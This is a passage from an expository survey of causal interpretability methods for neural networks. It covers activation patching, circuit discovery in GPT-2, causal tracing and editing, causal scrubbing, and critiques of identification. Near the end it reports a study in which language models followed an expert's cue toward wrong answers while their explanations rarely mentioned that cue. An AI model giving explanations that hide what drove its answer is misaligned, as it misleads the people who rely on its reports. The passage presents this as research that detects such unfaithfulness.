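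where m₁ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and m₂ its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then forced neurons to 0 one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose.

A neuron's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a selective neuron tended to do less harm, but almost all of that relationship came from the early layers. In an ImageNet classifier, selective neurons were no more important than the rest. Morcos and his colleagues warned that generating images to activate single neurons might therefore mislead. However, they had measured selectivity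 for whole classes rather than for features. A curve detector responds to curves in photographs of many classes, so it would score low however useful it was.

Removing one neuron at a time also misses redundancy. If two neurons do the same job, the network can lose either with little harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers removed many neurons together and found signs that selectivity was useful after all. In other experiments, losing a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos avoided these difficulties by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need selective neurons, and that learning them sometimes made performance worse. The original finding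 has also held up in at least one later test. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing the most selective neurons from a fully trained classifier did less harm than removing neurons at random.

### How much of an effect passes through one part

Ablation shows that a network depends on a part, but not what the part contributes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a more precise method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease is then direct, and part comes through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Vig and his colleagues treated neurons and other parts of a language model as mediators between the input words and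 the model's prediction.

The researchers applied the method to gender stereotypes in several versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measured the indirect effect through one neuron by leaving "nurse" in the sentence but giving that neuron the activation it would have had with "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" but holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

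Vig and colleagues did the same with attention heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that computes attention weights over the words so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. On sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. As a control, they also swapped the profession in sentences given to a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. The total effect averaged 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model.

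### Activation patching on one sentence

Activation patching uses the same trick of borrowing an activation from another run. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A natural next word is "Mary", since John is the one giving. To find out which parts of a model produce that answer, a researcher runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence and the researcher saves every activation.
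2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one part with its saved value from the clean run.

The two sentences have the same length and grammar and differ only in which name appears twice. If patching a part of the network moves the answer back towards "Mary", that part must carry information about which name is repeated.

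The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Here the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", because e³ is about 20. To compare results across sentences, researchers normalise the effect of a patch:

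effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Run | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head A from the clean run | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted, with head B from the clean run | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head C from the clean run | −4.5 | −0.25 |

Restoring head A brings back three quarters of the clean behaviour and makes "Mary" the more likely answer again. Restoring head B makes no difference, and restoring head C makes the right answer less likely.

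A researcher can also copy in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much of the correct output is lost. The two directions can disagree because restoring a part tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether the behaviour needs it. In the plus-sign network, for example, the clean input could be a plus sign and the corrupted input an empty grid. Restoring V alone in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because P also needs H, so V appears to have no effect. Copying V's value from the empty grid into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so V appears indispensable.

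### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with a refinement they called path patching. An ordinary patch can affect everything later in the model, but path patching sends the altered activation only to chosen later parts. This separates a head's direct influence on those parts from influence that passes through other heads. The researchers mostly ran the original sentence, patched in activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for heads whose patching lowered the logit difference.

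The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has already occurred and pass on the position of the first "John". Induction heads, which in other settings complete a repeated sequence, supply the same signal here with help from previous token heads. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads use the signal to turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers did not expect the last group, backup name movers. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over.

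Wang and his colleagues also supported the labels with methods other than patching. For example, to test whether the name movers copy names in general, they fed each head the representation of a name and measured how often that name was among the top five predictions. The rate was above 95% for the three name movers and below 20% for an average head.

They then proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences of the same form. This keeps the information that a name occurs at a certain place but removes information about which name it is.

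Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit containing just the first is perfectly faithful, but if an experimenter removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the model still works and the circuit fails. In a complete circuit C of a model M, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should therefore be small for every set K of heads in C. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a computer search for the worst set, head by head, found gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original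 logit difference, so the circuit was far from complete by this test.

Minimality requires that every head in the circuit be needed. A head counts as needed if, after some set of the circuit's other heads is removed, removing it as well noticeably changes the logit difference. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, since some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

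A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues built one without the backup and negative name movers, and its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. The simpler circuit did worse only on the completeness tests that used random sets and whole groups. On the worst-case search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They tried texts in which John and Mary go to a store, a separate sentence adds that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model now preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers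 acknowledged that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit. The account also covers only attention heads, which is a large gap. GPT-2 also contains layers of neurons called MLPs, and the model could not do the task when the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first.

### Where a model recalls a fact

In the other influential patching study of 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, retrieves a fact such as the city of the Space Needle. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" so that the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". Finally, they restored the original activations at one word and one layer at a time. They named this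 method causal tracing. It is activation patching with noise in place of a second sentence, and it tests the claim that restoring the activations at a particular location is enough to recover some of the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that word, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

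"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used weight edits to test whether a middle MLP stores facts that the model looks up by subject. If it does, a small change to its weights should be able to make the model put the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The paper presented this as support for the location it had identified, but critics later disputed that inference.

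### Tests of a whole explanation

Causal tracing and activation patching find the parts of a network that matter, but they don't show what those parts compute. Causal abstraction tests a proposed answer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues start with a simple step-by-step procedure that might describe the network and match each of its intermediate values to a place in the network. They then check whether changing a value in the procedure has the same effect as changing the matching place in the network.

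Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at location L, and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, but replaces the activations at L with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L also held z, the output would differ. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, and the hypothesis is fully correct only if the network gives the predicted answer for every pair. This test is much more demanding than showing that L affects the output.

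Geiger and his colleagues applied it to a version of BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and the model judged 88% of new pairs correctly. The researchers tested the hypothesis that it first worked out the relation between matching phrases and then combined the results. They chose 1,000 sentence pairs that the model judged correctly, swapped activations between all of them, and looked for the largest subset in which every swap had the predicted result. For almost every type of phrase, they found a sizeable subset for BERT and a much smaller one for a less accurate LSTM. The hypothesis was right about BERT for only some inputs.

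The experiment also showed how much an intervention can add to a probe. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every place Geiger and colleagues examined, even after Hewitt and Liang's correction for selectivity. The swaps worked at only a few of those places, so the model apparently used the information in only a small part of the network.

A year later, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that most researchers still judged explanations by ad hoc methods. Its *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a general test of a different claim, that nothing outside the explanation matters. A hypothesis about a model implies that many activations are interchangeable. Suppose a model takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C is irrelevant,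 and part D combines the results from A and B. On the input (5, 6, 7), an experimenter should then be able to use A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3, and C's activation from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these permitted swaps as possible at once, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Redwood Research preferred random swaps to setting activations to zero or to their average because when people say a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the input. This can be true even if later parts rely on its output staying within a normal range. The choice of method also affects results. Morcos and his colleagues found that replacing activations with their average did more damage than setting them to zero, while Wang and his colleagues found that zeros gave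 noisy results.

The team applied the test to its earlier account of how a small model decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A broad version of that account preserved up to 88% of the model's performance, but the full, detailed version preserved 72%. The standard description of induction heads, which complete a sequence like "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", preserved only 35% in a two-layer model. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along several more routes. Even a high score does not prove that an explanation is correct. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one the model uses, and an explanation that leaves out heads working against the right answer may score too high.

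Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, later commented that the work's main contribution was its negative results, and that these led the team to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He thought one reason few others adopted the test was that it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on very small models. Two years after causal scrubbing appeared, the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) still described most evaluations as ad hoc.

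### Automating the search for circuits

Wang and his colleagues found their circuit by hand, running one patching experiment after another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that several teams had followed the same routine. The teams chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the model, and patched repeatedly until only the important parts remained. Conmy and his colleagues automated the repeated patching with a program called ACDC.

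ACDC treats the model as a set of connections and works from the output back to the input. At each connection, it replaces the activation with one from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form a candidate circuit. This procedure tests whether those connections are enough to keep the model's predictions close to the original on the prompts used. It does not test what any of them compute, so a person still has to interpret the result.

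One trial used the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit. ACDC was less reliable in other trials. It tended to miss the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, because removing them looks like an improvement. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold, the measure and the type of corrupted prompt. Two other programs seemed somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits in networks with scrambled weights, where none should exist. Conmy and colleagues also pointed out that the published circuits were an imperfect standard for comparison, because the people who found them had probably missed connections. Later researchers avoided this problem by using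 networks whose circuits they had built themselves.

Most of these studies summarise their experiments in one average score, often without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to add one. For a score between 0 and 1, an experimenter who wants to be within ε of the true average with 95% confidence needs at most

n = ln(40) ÷ (2ε²)

randomly chosen tests. That is 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. The formula holds only if the experimenter fixes the number in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, which Asiaee also derives. Applied to circuits for the Mary and John task, the method showed that some apparent differences between techniques were too small to distinguish from chance. The margin covers only the chosen prompts and interventions, so a precise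 score can still say little about others.

### A network that adds on a clock face

The most thorough explanation from this period is of a tiny network trained on an artificial task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon memorized these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

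Nanda and his colleagues found that the network adds by rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then uses standard trigonometric identities, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

to find the sine and cosine of the combined angle. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

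One value of k would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network uses five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it added the five cosines with equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights that represent the input numbers contain only six substantial frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights that lead from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. Activations along the matching directions follow the predicted functions of a + b, which explain between 93% and 98% of the variation. Most neurons follow a simple formula with a single frequency.

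The interventions supported this account. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. If the account were incomplete, this substitution would normally have raised the error, so what it discarded seems to have been noise.

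The researchers also used this explanation to track the five frequencies separately during training. They saw the rotation mechanism grow gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor, so accuracy alone had not revealed this growth. Accuracy jumped suddenly later, as training removed the memorised answers.

The evidence for this account is strong because the weights, activations, ablations and substitution could each have contradicted it, and because anyone can check all 12,769 sums, just as they can check all 512 grids of the plus-sign network. But the account applies to the networks that Nanda and his colleagues trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task by changing the training settings. More recent work, including *On the Mechanism and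 Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), examines how training produces these frequencies from random starting weights.

### Attribution graphs

Nobody can study a large language model that thoroughly. In 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, described a way to trace a large model's computation through features instead of whole heads and layers. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose steps are easier to read.

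For a given prompt, the method then calculates how strongly each active feature and each input word directly affects every later feature and the output. These effects form an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from prompt to answer. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

Because the graph comes from an imitation, it is a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a hypothesis by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which supported "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".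 A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer, so the result is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step on this prompt.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version for open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, lets users draw a graph, set its features to any value and watch how the output changes. The announcement described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. The graphs take the model's attention weights as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. They therefore leave out the decisive step in the sentence about Mary and John, where the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John".

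Lindsey and his colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying, and the cases they published came from the successful quarter. The Dallas experiment is therefore strong evidence about the model's answer to one question, but it provides little evidence of how often the method would succeed on other people's prompts.

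## What a successful intervention does not prove

Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku ruled out one rival explanation of the model's answer, that it had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. An intervention rarely rules out every rival, because different explanations of a network can predict the same result for the same test. Ruling out the rest requires what statisticians call identification, which means showing that only one causal explanation fits the data and some stated assumptions.

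### Two explanations that pass one test

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x and has three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x

Its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which always equals x. The obvious explanation is that h₃ carries the input to the output. Neuron h₁ also holds a copy of x, but its weight into the output is 0. Neuron h₂ could affect the output, but its activation is 0 for every input.

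Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 5. Copying h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as the obvious explanation predicts. The researcher can also patch a direction across several neurons, such as the sum h₁ + h₂, and leave all perpendicular directions unchanged. The sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron, which raises the sum by 4 without changing the difference between them. The output again becomes 5.

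| Copied from the run on 5 | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum h₁ + h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The difference h₁ − h₂ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The claim that the input travels through h₃ and the claim that it travels through the sum of h₁ and h₂ therefore pass the same test equally well. But copying both h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect. Patching the sum works only because it uses the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to a value h₂ never takes when the network runs normally. Makelov and his colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

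### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. The model has to keep track of which name comes first, and they searched for a direction that carries this information. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger's group that trains a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. They ran one search over the neurons of an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and another over the residual stream just after that layer.

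The percentages below show how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

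The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output, like h₁. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model find the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect, which is good evidence that the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

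Geiger and others who had developed DAS objected to calling this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the test to h₃ in the three-neuron network by removing the disconnected part of its direction. The direction has such a part because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, the patch moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the explanation that Makelov's group considered correct.

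That figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than the original. Restoring it to full length, as patching a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5. But the same correction gives 5 for the rival direction through h₁ and h₂, so the test cannot distinguish the two explanations in this tiny network. Makelov's group had conceded that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with other parts of the model.

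Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They took this as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that if a patch lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the effect is about 50% on the percentage measure, although the answer stays the same. Makelov's group had argued that several parts of the model contribute to this task, so one part that shifts half the logit difference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also objected that, in an experiment on factual recall, Makelov's group had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

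Neither group thinks this MLP layer plays a significant part in the task. Makelov's group found that the layer's activations differ with the order of the names, but mainly in dimensions that have no effect on the output. The groups disagree about what to call the 46.7% effect and whether it should have suggested that the layer matters.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined a broader version of this puzzle in November. On the CausalGym benchmark, directions learned by DAS typically score two to three times as high as patching the entire state that contains them. The three-neuron network shows how patching a part can have a larger effect than patching the whole. Patching h₃ changes the output by +4, patching the sum changes it by +4, and patching the difference changes it by −4. These effects add up to the +4 from patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that effects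 add up in this way, at least approximately, in any network, so a part has a larger effect than the whole when patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Patching the best single direction in the three-neuron network moves the output from 1 to about 9.3, while patching all three neurons moves it only to 5.

DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find directions whose effect exceeds that of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They tested fourteen models, using the last internal state before the output. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not, by itself, stronger evidence that the model uses that direction. Patching the whole state requires no training and is a simple way to check for this excess.

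### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, edited the weights there, and took the success of the edits as evidence that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing places there than for other facts.

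"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023) tested whether causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model's layers, predicts where those facts can be edited. It used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that the model already stated correctly. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the range of layers that editing methods normally change, yet edits within that range still worked.

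One reason for caution is that edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the maximum possible change on average, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. The relationship between tracing and editing success was clearest when they made the editing task resemble causal tracing by adding noise to the subject's name, and even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an engineer can best change the model's answer.

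Dormant pathways offer an explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a patch along one direction closely approximates Meng's edits, and that the patch loses nearly all its effect without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. This makes a successful edit weak evidence about where the fact was stored before the edit, though it is not a defect in an editing method, whose purpose is to change the model.

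### Parts that replace one another

Dormant pathways can make an unused part look important. Self-repair can hide the importance of a part the network does use, because another part compensates when an experimenter removes it. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and part B adds whatever is needed to bring their total to 3. Normally A supplies all 3 and B adds nothing. If A is removed, B takes over and the score stays the same. Removing only B doesn't change the score either. A researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters.

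GPT-2 small has backup name movers, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar behaviour in large language models more generally. Makelov and colleagues cite that work as showing that patching can miss parts that matter. Removing several parts together can reveal such backups.

### Scores that move with the test

A faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter intervenes. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Asiaee then swapped activations from other images into matching neurons of the original and simplified networks and counted how often the two gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

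Both figures are correct. Light swaps keep the activations close to those of ordinary images, while heavy swaps create combinations that may never occur in use. A researcher who reports only "99% faithful" leaves out half of the result. The choice of measure also mattered. In a related test with heavy swaps, Asiaee got a score of 0.674 by counting matching answers and 0.578 by comparing probabilities, a gap too large to explain by chance.

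On the Mary and John task, circuits of very different sizes scored almost the same. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Results can also depend on the prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues (2024) for a circuit that passed on test prompts but was brittle on different ones.

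### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many rival explanations of a small network could get a perfect score. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one study, researchers ran every possible subset of a network without the rest and found 85 subsets, or circuits, that always gave the right answer. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

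They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both results are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that at least one result is true. They matched the steps of each algorithm to groups of neurons and tested every match by swapping activations. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm. Someone who had tested only one of the algorithms would have had good reason to think the network used it.

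The counts include explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons, so they don't represent 45,000 different algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it unusually easy to explain in many ways. Training networks on more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, however, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Nobody can make such a count for a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

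Choosing the smallest circuit would not establish which explanation is correct, because several circuits may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. The researchers also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

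### Demands for stated assumptions

By 2026, several critics wanted authors to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrowed this standard from economics. Economists who claim that a policy caused an effect are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show this, so that critics know what to challenge.

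Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would rule out other causes. Lin and Liu chose the papers to make their case, and only one person classified them, so the results do not show how common the practice is.

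Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not tell whether the main text had such a section. The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The count of papers that used a score in place of an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

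Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on these counts. They want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. A section in the main text should then list the assumptions, test them or say what would refute them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, one assumption would be that the circuit includes every route the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested this and reported that their circuit fell well short, so authors can examine their assumptions without a dedicated section. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors may also add the section as a formality.

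Joshi and colleagues focus on the wording of claims. They use a ladder of three kinds of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusals?
- Intervention: does changing those activations make refusals more or less common?
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

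A probe that predicts refusals from a model's activations shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. A patch that produces refusals shows that changing those activations can cause them on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found "the" refusal mechanism, since other mechanisms might also produce them. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. They add that words such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field, so researchers who used them may not have meant the stronger claim.

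The third question is in one respect easier for networks than for people. A network without built-in randomness gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a changed activation and compare the outputs. But deciding what to hold fixed during the rerun is still hard, and so is showing that the activation represents only refusal.

A better control can help with that last difficulty. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the models still used this cue when explaining their answers, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that represented it. In one model, the direction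 predicted the cue very accurately and affected the explanation more than random directions with similar geometry did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed, and the usual control with random directions would have missed this.

Asiaee's margins of error show only how precisely an experimenter has measured a score, and Asiaee explicitly separates this problem from identification. A researcher could measure the effect of patching h₁ + h₂ in the three-neuron network without error and still draw the wrong conclusion about how the network works.

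### When prediction and control are enough

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues read part of Wu's defence of DAS this way. In a related argument in 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks.

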